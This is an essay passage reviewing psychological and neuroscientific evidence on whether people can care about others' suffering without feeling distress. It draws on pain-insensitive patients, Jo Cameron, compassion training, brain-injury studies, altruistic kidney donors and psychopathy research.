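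Finally, the drug may have removed one of several motives. The parent in the earlier example puts a weight of 0.3 on her child's suffering and 0.7 on her own distress. If the suffering and the distress are both 5, doing nothing counts as a loss of 5 to her. Her own effort is also weighted at 0.7, so she will make any effort up to about 7, because 0.7 × 7 is just under 5. If a pill removes her distress, the loss from doing nothing falls to 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, and she will make an effort only up to about 2. She helps much less even though she cares about the child as much as before.

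How much help remains is therefore more informative than how much has gone. If she had no concern at all, she would make no effort once the pill had worked. The rats on the higher dose of midazolam came close to this, with one opening in twelve days, whereas for most of the choices the students in Vienna helped as much as people who hadn't taken the pill. But by the students' own ratings, the pill barely reduced their distress, so their helping isn't good evidence that concern can survive without distress.

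In a better experiment, researchers would lower people's distress, check that they had done so, tell them plainly how much the other person was suffering, and then ask for a small favour. But the dulling would last only an afternoon. Participants might still help out of habit formed over years of ordinary sympathy, whereas someone born with very little sense of pain has had to learn to care without that sense.

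## Can people who feel little distress still care?

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They can still feel other kinds of distress, such as fear, loneliness and sadness. Persson and Savulescu think that concern comes from imagining what others suffer, and they claimed that people with this condition can't adequately imagine pain. If that is right, we would expect them to care less about other people's pain.

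Paul, who has never felt pain, says in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* that he finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain, because pain is hard to understand if you don't feel it. As a boy he once broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't let him have crisps before dinner. A child who can do that has no obvious way of knowing what a broken finger is like for anyone else. But Paul is describing trouble with understanding pain and showing empathy, and he doesn't say that he would leave an injured person without help.

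### Judging pain without having felt it

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared people with congenital insensitivity to pain with people who have ordinary sensitivity. Participants rated how painful imaginary situations would be from verbal descriptions alone. The patients' ratings were no different from the other group's, presumably because they had heard people talk about pain all their lives. They were also about as ready as the other group to infer pain from facial expressions.

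The groups differed when Danziger's team showed them video clips of painful events in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react. The patients rated these events as less painful, disagreed more among themselves, and had a weaker aversive response. So a nurse with this condition might accurately judge the suffering of a burned man who grimaces, but underestimate that of a man with an equally severe burn who lies still, facing the wall. She could make this mistake while caring about him as much as her colleagues did, and a monitor by the bed might correct it.

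Among the patients, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy judged other people's pain to be greater. In the comparison group, empathy scores were unrelated to these judgments. Danziger and colleagues infer that someone who can't draw on his own experience of pain will underestimate other people's unless he has enough empathy to compensate. This is plausible, but the influence could also run the other way, since believing that other people's pain is terrible gives a patient more reason to be upset by it.

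*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients who couldn't feel pain and 13 other people while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. The insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which also respond when people are in pain themselves, became active in both groups. Some researchers had taken this overlap to mean that we understand another person's pain by simulating it with our own pain circuits, but the patients had no pain of their own to simulate.

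Danziger's team suggest that the activity reflects how emotionally unpleasant the scenes were. The patients had felt grief and rejection, which involve the same regions, and may have drawn on those experiences. However, people in the comparison group whose brains responded more in these regions also showed more bodily arousal, and this link was missing in the patients.

Later descriptions of these patients seem to conflict. *The Anatomy of Suffering* refers to their "blunted" responses to other people's pain, which fits the silent video clips, whereas *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes their brain responses as preserved, which fits the scans. The hypnosis paper adds two reasons for caution about the scans. The patients also used regions at the front of the brain, so they may have worked out what the victims felt by taking their perspective. And brains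 that developed without pain may be organised differently, in which case we can learn little from them about how losing the ability to feel pain would affect an ordinary adult.

Still, people regularly feel for others whose experiences they can't have had. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* quotes the pain researcher Marco Loggia, who asks how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, and how a man can understand menstrual pain. The studies of patients who can't feel pain make it unlikely that being upset by someone's pain requires having felt the same thing. But the patients had no chance to help anyone in these studies, so the results are evidence about feeling and judgement, and only indirectly about concern.

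If people learned to care through their own pain, those who have had more of it might care more. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives evidence for and against this idea. Its author had a painful inflammation of the gullet as a teenager, and thinks it is probably one reason why preventing suffering seems so urgent to him. He also cites studies in which people who had been through more adversity reported more empathy and compassion. But he knows many people in Switzerland and Berlin who work to reduce suffering mainly on theoretical grounds, without having suffered much, and his own empathy hasn't noticeably faded in the years since he recovered.

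Ongoing pain may have the opposite effect. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, people with complete spinal injuries scored lower than healthy people on empathic concern and on taking other people's perspectives, and those in chronic pain seemed less inclined to respond helpfully. Such an injury changes much else in a person's life, so pain may not be the cause. But remembering pain could plausibly help people understand what others go through, while being in pain keeps their attention on themselves.

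### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher from the Scottish Highlands, is more like the nurse on the burns ward because she reports almost no anxiety or fear as well as almost no pain. Doctors noticed her insensitivity to pain when she was 66, after she needed no strong painkillers following a hand operation that most people find very painful. She told them that she often smelled her flesh burning before she noticed an injury.

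*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) traces her condition to two genetic changes that she inherited together. One is common, and the other is a small deletion in a stretch of DNA that researchers hadn't previously described. Together they seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the blood of four other people.

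Cameron scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, and also 0 for depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But her insensitivity to pain isn't total. Habib's team found that she was less sensitive than usual to painful heat, and Neatorama's *The Painless Woman* (2019) reports that she has some normal perception of other kinds of pain.

Those questionnaires are about a person's own moods. Most of what the public knows about Cameron's concern for other people comes from what she has told journalists. In the New Yorker profile *A world without pain*, Ariel Levy writes that Cameron cries easily when someone tells her a sad story. Political news makes her indignant, and she goes on a protest march in response. When something bad happens, she immediately looks for a way to improve things, then doesn't dwell on it. The New York Times' *How Pain Tolerance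 and Anxiety Seem to Be Connected* (2019) reports that she has felt sad when people close to her died.

Cameron feels sadness and some indignation, but she seems to lack dread, panic and worry. If her account is accurate, someone can be moved by other people's troubles and want to do something about them without being anxious about them. This matters because anxiety is a large part of what most people mean by feeling bad for someone. We can't tell from her account whether she would still care if she lost the sadness too.

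Her case also shows how a kind person without the feeling can misjudge others' pain. SBS's *At 71, Jo has never felt pain or anxiety* reports that childbirth felt to her like "a tickle", and that she later told expectant mothers not to worry, because it wasn't as bad as people say. She presumably meant to comfort them. Her mistake fits the experiments on pain-insensitive patients, who knew in general that things hurt but underestimated the pain of particular injuries. NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering* reports that Cameron could tell when others were upset or hurt, but for most of her life assumed they had injured themselves worse than she had.

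One clear counterexample, however rare, is enough to refute the claim that nobody can care about others without anxiety. But Cameron has to be a clear counterexample, and a sceptic could say that crying at sad stories and attending marches demanded very little of her. We would want to know what she does when helping is tedious and nobody will hear about it. She spent years teaching in a primary school, which is some evidence that she cares, though teachers differ in how much they care about children.

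A single case is much weaker evidence about causes. *The Woman without Pain* (2020) notes that the scientists studying Cameron's genes wonder how much of her friendly, untroubled character comes from her mutations. She might have been just as warm with ordinary genes and more worry. She has also long had memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence, so a lack of anxiety doesn't explain everything unusual about her. To learn whether her condition makes people more or less caring, researchers would need to compare more people who have it with their relatives.

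### Learning to feel warmth

Bloom's case for compassion without anguish relied partly on experiments in which the psychologists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer tried to teach it through practice.

In *Differential Pattern of Functional Brain Plasticity after Compassion and Empathy Training* (2014), Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues taught one group of volunteers first to share other people's suffering as fully as they could, and then to feel compassion, using a meditation in which people practise feeling warmth and good will towards someone they love and then more widely. A comparison group did memory training. At each stage, the volunteers watched short videos, some of which showed people suffering, and rated how good and how bad they felt.

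After the empathy course, the suffering in the videos made the volunteers feel worse than it had before. Memory training had no such effect. After the compassion course, the increase in negative affect was gone and positive affect had risen. Scans showed that the empathy course increased activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, while the compassion course increased it in separate regions, including the ventral striatum, which also responds to rewards.

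The compassion course removed only the extra distress that the empathy course had just produced. The volunteers ended with about as much unpleasant feeling as they had started with, plus warmth, so they were not like the nurse on her drug. The team's earlier study, *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect after Compassion Training* (2013), suggests the same thing. Its volunteers learned compassion without first learning to share suffering, and the main change was that they reported more positive feeling, even while watching people in distress.

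Another difficulty is that everyone in the trained group learned empathy first, so some of the later fall in negative affect could have happened because the effects of that first course were wearing off. The memory group helps to rule out the explanation that people just got used to the videos, but not this one. People who have spent days practising warmth towards strangers also know roughly what the experimenters hope to hear, so their reports may be biased. The scans are less open to that objection, though they would presumably also show the effects of deliberately summoning up warm feelings.

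Compassion training also seems to affect behaviour. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game* (2011), Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer found that people who had taken such a course helped strangers more in a computer game, while people who had trained their memory did not. The stakes in a game are low, but the result fits the idea that warmth can support helping, as it would have to for the nurse to carry on without her pangs. A stricter test would be whether people still helped when it was inconvenient after training had reduced their distress well below its usual level.

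### Injury to the front of the brain

Brain damage can remove feeling more thoroughly than training does. The most relevant region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. It is involved in emotion and in judging how much things are worth to a person. Damage to it can produce the "acquired sociopathy" mentioned earlier, and the effects depend on the person's age when the damage happens.

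*Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition after Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes the best-known adult case, a man called EVR. He was a successful accountant until his mid-thirties, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Afterwards he went bankrupt, couldn't keep a job and went through two divorces, although his intelligence was still well above average. Later tests showed that he could reason about social and moral problems at least as well as most people. He still knew how to treat people but had lost much of his ability to act on that knowledge. "Sociopathy" is a misleading name for this, because most of the harm he did was to himself.

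*Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who were injured much earlier in life than EVR. A car ran over one of them when she was 15 months old, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed little sign of guilt. The woman had a baby and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. Unlike EVR, both also reasoned poorly about moral problems, which they tended to treat as a matter of avoiding punishment.

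Two cases are few, but a later study found a similar contrast. In *Arrested Development* (2014), Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues asked patients about simple imaginary situations in which a person could gain by breaking a moral rule or hurting someone. Patients whose damage dated from childhood or adolescence approved of the selfish action more often than other people. Patients injured as adults rejected it about as often as anyone else.

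This is some of the best evidence that people need feeling to *acquire* concern, even if they can later keep part of it without the feeling. But the region does more than produce feelings, and the children may have had trouble learning from the consequences of any action, including ones that hurt only themselves. Anderson's two patients, for example, failed to learn from punishment. The children's indifference to other people's pain may be one result of a general learning problem.

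The adult patients still *said* that it was wrong to hurt people for gain. Like the nurse's own answer about whether she cares, this is weak evidence of what they would do for someone when helping took some trouble.

### Effort for somebody else

Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for Prosocial Motivation*. They compared 25 people with damage to this region, 15 people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 40 healthy people. Participants chose repeatedly between resting and making a physical effort to earn a reward, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person.

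Researchers often describe choices of this kind by saying that effort reduces the value of a reward. In one common version, the value of working is

*V* = *R* − *kE*²,

where *R* is the reward, *E* is the effort and *k* is how much the person minds effort. Suppose that the reward is 10 and the effort is 4. Someone with a *k* of 0.3 values working at 10 − 4.8, or 5.2, and so she works. If her *k* is 0.7 when the reward goes to somebody else, the value is 10 − 11.2, which is below zero, and she rests. (These numbers are invented.) Most people have a higher *k* for others than for themselves. The gap is a rough measure of how much less they care about a stranger's reward than about their own.

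The people with ventromedial damage earned less for the other person than either comparison group. They discounted the other person's rewards more steeply as the effort rose, and when they did choose to work for the other person, they used less force. The comparison included people with brain damage elsewhere, so having a brain injury doesn't by itself explain these results. The patients also couldn't have missed a cue, as the nurse might without her pang, because they were told what the other person stood to gain.

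These patients presumably learned to care about others in the ordinary way, then lost part of the brain that supports emotion and became less willing to exert themselves for someone else. That seems to count against the idea that concern survives the loss of feeling, but the experiment didn't isolate feeling. The same region helps people weigh costs against benefits, and if the damage reduced the value the patients placed on another person's gain, it may have reduced their concern without first affecting their feelings. The patients' effort also earned the other person a reward rather than relief from suffering. Someone who won't squeeze a handle to win a stranger a little money might still do it to spare him a shock.

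The location of the damage also mattered. Damage towards the middle of the region made people less helpful, but people with damage towards the side helped *more* than people injured elsewhere did. This second result would be hard to explain if helping depended simply on how much emotional brain tissue a person had left.

The brain may process other people's rewards partly in separate regions. Lockwood's review of the anatomy of empathy describes an experiment that scanned people while they considered what a reward was worth after subtracting the effort of getting it. Activity in one part of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked this value when the reward was for another person but not when it was for the participant. The ventral striatum showed the reverse pattern. This helps explain how an injury could change how much a person values other people's good without changing his own ambitions,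 though it doesn't show what either region has to do with feeling.

### What people report after a brain injury

Most survivors of brain injury have damage that extends beyond a single region. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* (Clements, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) pooled 29 questionnaire studies that compared adults who had had strokes, tumours, blows to the head and other injuries with people who had not. In the table, *g* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and a negative number means that the injured group scored lower. A "low" score is at least one standard deviation below the usual average.

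| What the questionnaires measured | Studies | *g* (95% interval) | Low scores, injured | Low scores, uninjured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 19 | −0.68 (−0.86 to −0.49) | 31% | 12% |
| Affective empathy | 12 | −0.43 (−0.65 to −0.21) | 35% | 20% |
| Empathic concern | 17 | −0.38 (−0.63 to −0.13) | 22% | 15% |
| Personal distress | 10 | −0.08 (−0.51 to 0.35) | 15% | 11% |

A *g* of −0.43 means that about two thirds of uninjured people score higher than the average injured person. That is a noticeable difference, but the two groups overlap a great deal, and most injured people didn't have low scores on any one of these measures. (Clements and colleagues had to simulate many of the individual scores from each study's average and spread, so the percentages are rougher than they look.)

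On average, injured people reported less sharing of others' feelings and less sympathy, but about as much personal distress. This is close to the opposite of what the nurse's drug does. If Batson is right that personal distress makes people want to get away, this combination is also bad for a patient's family.

The studies behind the average for personal distress vary widely, though. Clements and colleagues estimate that the true difference in a new study could be anywhere from −1.62 to 1.45, or from much less distress than normal to much more. Three of the studies found significantly more distress in the injured group and one found significantly less. Some injuries leave people apathetic and others make it hard for them to control their reactions, so these effects may have roughly cancelled out in the average. The questions are also partly responsible, because most of them ask how a person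 copes in an emergency. A man who loses control whenever something goes wrong will score high, even if other people's suffering doesn't ordinarily affect him.

Patients' sympathy varied with the location of their brain injury. In three studies of damage to the insula, the region that responded in Danziger's patients, empathic concern was very much lower (−1.55). Four studies of frontal damage found a smaller difference (−0.47). This fits the view that sympathy depends on regions that also register unpleasant feeling, but three small insula studies can't establish it.

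Clements and colleagues suggest that an injury might reduce sympathy either by damaging the regions that produce it or by reducing the sharing of feelings that arouses it. If the second explanation is right, Batson was wrong to doubt that feeling *for* people requires feeling *as* they do. We can't tell from the averages which is right, because both sympathy and the sharing of feelings were lower, and the studies often measured them in different people. It would be more informative to find a group of patients who no longer shared anyone's feelings but still felt sorry for them.

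The analysis relies entirely on patients' self-reports, and brain injury can damage insight. Relatives and friends often report a greater loss of empathy than the patients do. A woman whose husband no longer asks how she is may know more about his concern for her than he does. The true losses are therefore probably larger than those in the table, and they may be largest in the patients who are least able to report them.

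### Giving a kidney to a stranger

Some people donate a kidney to a stranger. If concern depended on feeling bad about other people's suffering, one might expect these donors to be unusually prone to distress.

In *Unselfish Traits and Social Decision-Making Patterns Characterize Six Populations of Real-World Extraordinary Altruists* (2023), Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, led by the psychologist Abigail Marsh, studied people who had given a kidney to a stranger alongside several other groups, including liver donors, heroic rescuers and humanitarian aid workers. Three things best distinguished these altruists from ordinary people. They were higher in honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes being fair and unwilling to exploit others, they put more weight on the welfare of people distant from them, and they reported less personal distress. Greater empathic concern was not among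 the three, though most people would probably guess it first.

To measure the weight people put on others, the researchers used a task about *social discounting*, which is the tendency to value a benefit less when it goes to someone less close. Participants imagine a list of people numbered from 1, the person closest to them, up to 100, a near stranger, and decide how much money they would give up for someone at a particular place on the list. A simple formula describes most people's choices fairly well:

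*v* = *V*/(1 + *kN*),

where *V* is what they would give up for someone as close as possible, *N* is the other person's place on the list, and *k* is how steeply their generosity falls off. With a *k* of 0.05, a person would give up 80 per cent of *V* for the fifth person on the list and 17 per cent for the hundredth. With a *k* of 0.01, the figures are 95 and 50 per cent. Those values of *k* are made up, but the altruists differed from other people in this direction. They cared about strangers more nearly as they cared about friends.

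This measure is based on what people choose, so it comes closer to measuring concern than a questionnaire about tender feelings does. But the choices are about money, and some rich people would give a stranger fifty pounds more readily than an hour of their time. That limitation matters less for people who have donated a kidney to a stranger, because they have already given up something other than money.

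The altruists' low personal distress is harder to interpret, because selection may have produced it. Transplant centres screen living donors psychologically and may turn away someone who seems likely to become overwhelmed. A person who panics in hospitals is also unlikely to volunteer. So distress may keep people from becoming donors without affecting how much they care, though that would still be a problem for the view that personal distress drives people to help. The researchers also tested the altruists after they had acted, and some may have become calmer because they had come through something frightening. Screening can't explain the low distress among rescuers, because nobody interviews them before they run into a burning house, but anyone too distressed to go in is still left out of that group.

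People who give a kidney to a stranger don't seem to be people who feel little. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self-Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Cardinale and colleagues, 2018) compared brain scans of 25 such donors with scans of 27 people who had not donated. In the front part of the insula, the donors' responses to a stranger's pain were more like their responses to their own. An earlier study by Marsh's team found that donors' brains also reacted more strongly than other people's to frightened faces. If these responses involve feeling, donors may be more affected by other people's pain than most of us are, and also less inclined to panic about it. The scans can't show that they do involve feeling, because the insula also responds to things that are merely striking. But until someone finds a donor who seems unmoved by a stranger's pain both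 in the scanner and on the questionnaire, donors are better evidence that people can care without panicking than that they can care without feeling.

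## Do people high in psychopathy lack feeling for others?

The evidence is mixed on whether people high in psychopathy lack feeling for others. The usual view is that they know when someone is suffering but feel little or nothing about it. People who use psychopathy to argue about the nature of concern tend to assume that this view is right.

Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who published *The Mask of Sanity* in 1941, is one of the two main sources of the usual view. In *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023) credit him with noticing an "emotion paradox" in which highly psychopathic people could understand emotional information but couldn't use it to guide their actions. For example, a man might correctly explain why his wife was crying but do nothing to comfort her.

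Cleckley's idea was slow to catch on. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a leading critic of the psychopathy diagnosis, says in The Marshall Project's *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025) that Cleckley was frustrated until his death in 1984 because most researchers either rejected the idea or couldn't agree on how to define it. In 1991, Robert Hare published his checklist, which allowed different researchers to score the same person and often get the same result. Hare also wrote a bestseller that called psychopaths "social predators who charm, manipulate, and ruthlessly plow their way through life".

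### How crying might teach a child not to hit

Cleckley and Hare described people with shallow emotions. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair tried to explain how a lack of feeling could lead to cruelty. He started from an observation about animals. When a dog that is losing a fight bares its throat, the winner usually stops attacking. Blair suggested that people have a similar *violence inhibition mechanism*, which sad faces, frightened faces and crying set off. In a young child, it would work roughly like this:

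1. A girl hits her brother to get his toy truck, and he cries.
2. She finds the crying unpleasant, without having had to learn to, and she stops.
3. After this has happened several times, she associates hitting with the unpleasant feeling, and the mere thought of hitting him begins to put her off.
4. The same thing happens with other acts that make him cry, such as taking his food, and she comes to think of them all as bad.

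A standard model of conditioning shows where this could go wrong. Let *V* be how unpleasant she finds the thought of hitting, and let λ (lambda) be how unpleasant she finds the crying. Each time she hits her brother and he cries, *V* changes by

Δ*V* = α(λ − *V*),

where α is how fast she learns. Suppose that λ is 10 and α is 0.3. Then *V* is 3 after one incident, 5.1 after two and about 8.3 after five. If crying hardly bothers her, so that λ is only 2, *V* never rises above 2, however often he cries. If crying bothers her as much as it does other children but she learns slowly, with an α of 0.05, *V* is only 2.3 after five incidents but 9.2 after fifty. (These numbers are invented.)

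Under Blair's proposal, psychopathic people would have a low λ for other people's distress. People whose frontal lobes were injured in infancy may instead have a low α for all consequences. A girl with a low λ for others' crying can still learn that hitting gets her sent to her room, because she dislikes being sent there. She may therefore behave well whenever a parent is in the house.

This mechanism would give people a reason not to cause suffering. It is less clear why the mechanism would lead them to relieve suffering they didn't cause. It might even make a nurse reluctant to change a dressing, because the patient would cry out. So if Blair is right, psychopathic people lack something that could help concern develop, but it isn't the whole of concern.

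### Callous children

If a weak response to distress precedes callousness, the weak response should be visible in childhood. Lockwood says the emotional and behavioural problems of children with psychopathic traits generally resemble those of adults with such traits. She also calls psychopathy "perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder".

Brain scans give some support to Blair's account. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, summarise two studies of children with conduct disorder who looked at pictures of other people in pain. The front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which also respond to a person's own pain, responded less in these children than in others. The more callous the children were, the weaker the response. In one of the studies, by Abigail Marsh's team, young people with psychopathic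 traits showed a reduced response in the insula and the amygdala when they imagined injuries to someone else, but not when they imagined being hurt themselves. (The amygdala helps to detect threats and other things that matter to a person.)

In another study that Decety and colleagues cite, psychopathic young offenders saw people being injured. The parts of their brains that deal with movement and touch reacted more strongly than usual, but an early electrical sign of emotional arousal was missing. They seem to have registered the injury in some bodily way without being alarmed by it.

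These studies are compatible with Blair's account, but they don't show that the weak response to distress came before the callous behaviour. A twelve-year-old boy who has been hurting other children since he was five has seen a lot of crying, and he may have got used to it. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure responses to distress in very young children and see which of them later became callous.

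### A finger in the door

Decety's team studied 121 men in a North American prison. On Hare's checklist, 37 scored 30 or more, 44 scored between 21 and 29, and 40 scored 20 or less. While in a brain scanner, each man looked at photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations (such as a finger caught in a door) and others in harmless ones. Before each set, the experimenters told him to imagine these things happening either to him or to someone else.

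When the men imagined the injuries happening to themselves, the most psychopathic group responded more strongly than the least psychopathic group in the insula and the midcingulate cortex. When they imagined the injuries happening to someone else, the most psychopathic group responded less strongly in the insula and several other regions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopathic people are emotionally numb in general, since these men seem to have found the thought of being hurt themselves unpleasant.

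Individuals' scores were only modestly related to their brain responses, however. People who scored higher on Factor 1 of the checklist, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as glibness, shallow affect and callousness, tended to have a weaker insula response to another person's pain. The correlation was −0.27, so Factor 1 accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The correlation with Factor 2, which covers impulsiveness and antisocial conduct, was almost as large (−0.25).

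Decety and colleagues also found that the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, was more active when psychopathic men imagined someone else in pain. They suggest that these men may enjoy other people's distress. But compassion training also increases activity there when trainees watch others suffer, and researchers don't conclude from this that the trainees enjoy the suffering.

The same difficulty affects the main result because, as Decety and colleagues acknowledge, the pain regions also seem to respond to other striking events. A weak response could mean that a man felt little for the person in the picture or that the picture bored him. If he didn't care about the person, he might well be bored, and his lack of concern would then explain the weak response.

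### Asking them to empathise

A study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, also from 2013, suggests that attention matters a lot. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes how adults with psychopathy watched clips of a hand being hurt and later had the same things done to their own hands. The researchers measured how much the brain's response to the clips overlapped with its response to real pain. The overlap was smaller in psychopathic people than in the comparison group when participants simply watched, but similar in both groups when the researchers told them to imagine what the person in the clip was feeling.

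Either of two differences between the studies could explain why this result seems to contradict Decety's, whose prisoners were also using their imaginations. First, Decety's team told the men to imagine the *situation* happening to someone else and showed each picture for only 1.4 seconds. A man could follow that instruction by thinking "that's someone else's finger", without considering how the person felt, whereas Meffert's participants had to think about what the other person felt. Second, Decety's team compared the strength of the response in particular regions, while Meffert's looked for overlap with each person's own pain. Only an experiment that used both instructions on the same people could show which difference is responsible.

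Meffert's result suggests a distinction between *ability* and *propensity*. A woman who grew up speaking French may never speak it in London unless a tourist asks her for directions. Similarly, a person may be able to feel for others but hardly ever do so unless prompted.

Suppose one man feels sympathy at a strength of 8 out of 10 when he attends to someone's suffering, but attends to it only one time in ten. Another attends eight times in ten but feels sympathy at a strength of only 1. Both average 0.8, so an experimenter who showed them pictures of suffering without any instructions might think they were alike. If she told them both to attend, the first man's average would rise to 8 and the second man's only to 1.

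*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* similarly argues that most experiments in the field have recorded how people react while they sit and look at something, so they show that psychopathic people *don't* respond normally, but not that they *can't*. The same distinction may apply to working out what other people see or think. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a study by Lindsay Drayton and colleagues in which psychopathic people could take another person's perspective deliberately but were less likely to do it automatically.

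The nurse on her drug differs from Meffert's participants because she couldn't bring her pang back by trying. If the participants could produce the feeling when asked, they had the capacity for it and weren't using it. But the evidence that they could is a pattern of brain activity during a task. People who can vividly imagine a burnt hand might produce much the same pattern while feeling no sympathy for the injured person.

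### Larsen's count

Larsen's more basic objection is that nobody has shown that psychopathic people have less empathy than others. *Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues, is a systematic review of 66 studies that tested the empathy of people assessed with versions of Hare's checklist. The studies had 5,711 participants in total and reported 1,672 results, of which only 182, about 11 per cent, were statistically significant. Larsen's team concludes that there is little evidence that people who score high on the checklist differ from others in empathy.

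Averaging the results would have been more informative, but the studies' poor reporting made that difficult. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, which summarises the review, explains that more than a third of the studies left out necessary statistics and that researchers left more than a fifth of the results unreported. About half of the data would have been missing or partly guesswork.

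But a count of significant results can mislead, because a small study often misses a real difference. The 66 studies had about 87 participants each on average. For a study of *n* people and a true correlation of *r*, the expected test score is about

*z* = √(*n* − 3) × artanh(*r*),

and a result counts as significant if its score is further from zero than 1.96. With 87 people, this gives the following chances.

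| True correlation between psychopathy and empathy | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| −0.1 | 15% |
| −0.2 | 46% |
| −0.35 | 92% |

The 11 per cent figure makes a large and general lack of empathy very unlikely, but it can't exclude a sizeable deficit in one part of empathy, such as sympathy for people in pain, if most of the tests were about something else. If every test in the review had measured the same thing in a study of average size, we'd expect 11 per cent from a true correlation of about −0.08, which is close to zero. But the tests measured many different things, and the same percentage would result if one test in fifteen had a true correlation of −0.35 and the others had none.

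Larsen's team also compared studies by statistical power, and this comparison is a better argument than the count itself. Studies with more power, which should be better at detecting real differences, had null results 89.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for weaker studies. This is what we'd expect if some of the positive findings in the weaker studies were flukes that got published because they were positive.

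A meta-analysis by Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, seems to support Larsen. It found an average correlation of −0.01 between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to 0.09. The correlation was 0.02 for Factor 1 alone, where the standard account predicts the clearest deficit.

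This result has less to do with feeling for others than the paper's title suggests. Eisenbarth's team wanted to know whether interviews and questionnaires about psychopathy give the same answers, and only eight eligible studies had used both. In three of these, participants identified emotions, and in two they did tasks that measured impulsiveness, such as gambling games. Two others were about regulating emotion, and one was about learning to fear a signal. A man's willingness to keep pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst, for example, is very weak evidence of whether he feels sorry for anyone. The team left out brain scans and bodily measures because too few of the eligible studies had them. They warn against treating their result as a firm answer about psychopathy and emotion.

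### Studies that find less sympathy

People who score high on psychopathy questionnaires say they feel less for others. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people from the general population. Psychopathy correlated negatively with affective empathy (−0.35), more strongly than narcissism (−0.13) or Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative outlook (−0.29). But psychopathy scores accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in affective empathy.

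A much larger analysis found a smaller difference. In 2022, Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Those higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. The gap in affective empathy corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.2. With a gap of that size, about a third of the people high in psychopathy would score above the comparison group's average, which would be unexpected if they had no feeling for others.

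Antisocial groups had a different profile, scoring 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy but only 0.11 lower on affective empathy. So breaking the law seems to be associated with misreading people, whereas psychopathy is associated more with not being moved by their feelings. Studies that treat prisoners and psychopaths as one group will blur these two patterns.

The best evidence from prisons comes from *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 804 prisoners two scales of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, empathic concern and perspective taking, and had trained staff score the men on Hare's checklist. Men with higher Factor 1 scores reported less empathic concern, even after the researchers allowed for perspective taking. Men with higher Factor 2 scores reported less perspective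 taking, once the researchers allowed for empathic concern. The 178 men who scored 30 or more on the checklist also reported less empathic concern than the 289 who scored 20 or less, and differences in age, intelligence, race and drug use didn't explain this.

This result is more useful than another correlation between two questionnaires because someone other than the prisoner rated his psychopathy. It also concerns sympathy specifically, unlike most of the tasks in Eisenbarth's analysis. Its main weakness is that the difference could be reliable but slight, since a study of 804 people can detect a correlation smaller than 0.1. The men also rated their own sympathy, and Radecki's team points out that people's ratings of their own empathy may not match their test results.

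### Why the results disagree

The simplest explanation is that the studies used different tasks. According to Palo Alto University's summary, Larsen's review covered two kinds of test. One consists mainly of questionnaires and similar tools, and in the other, participants look at a face or watch a video and name the emotion the person is showing. Emotion recognition is a form of cognitive empathy, and even Cleckley thought that psychopathic people were good at understanding emotions, so the standard account still holds if they can tell fear from surprise as well as everyone else. Participants in these recognition tests are also told to pay attention, so the tests measure ability, while a question about how often you feel tender towards people less fortunate than you measures propensity.

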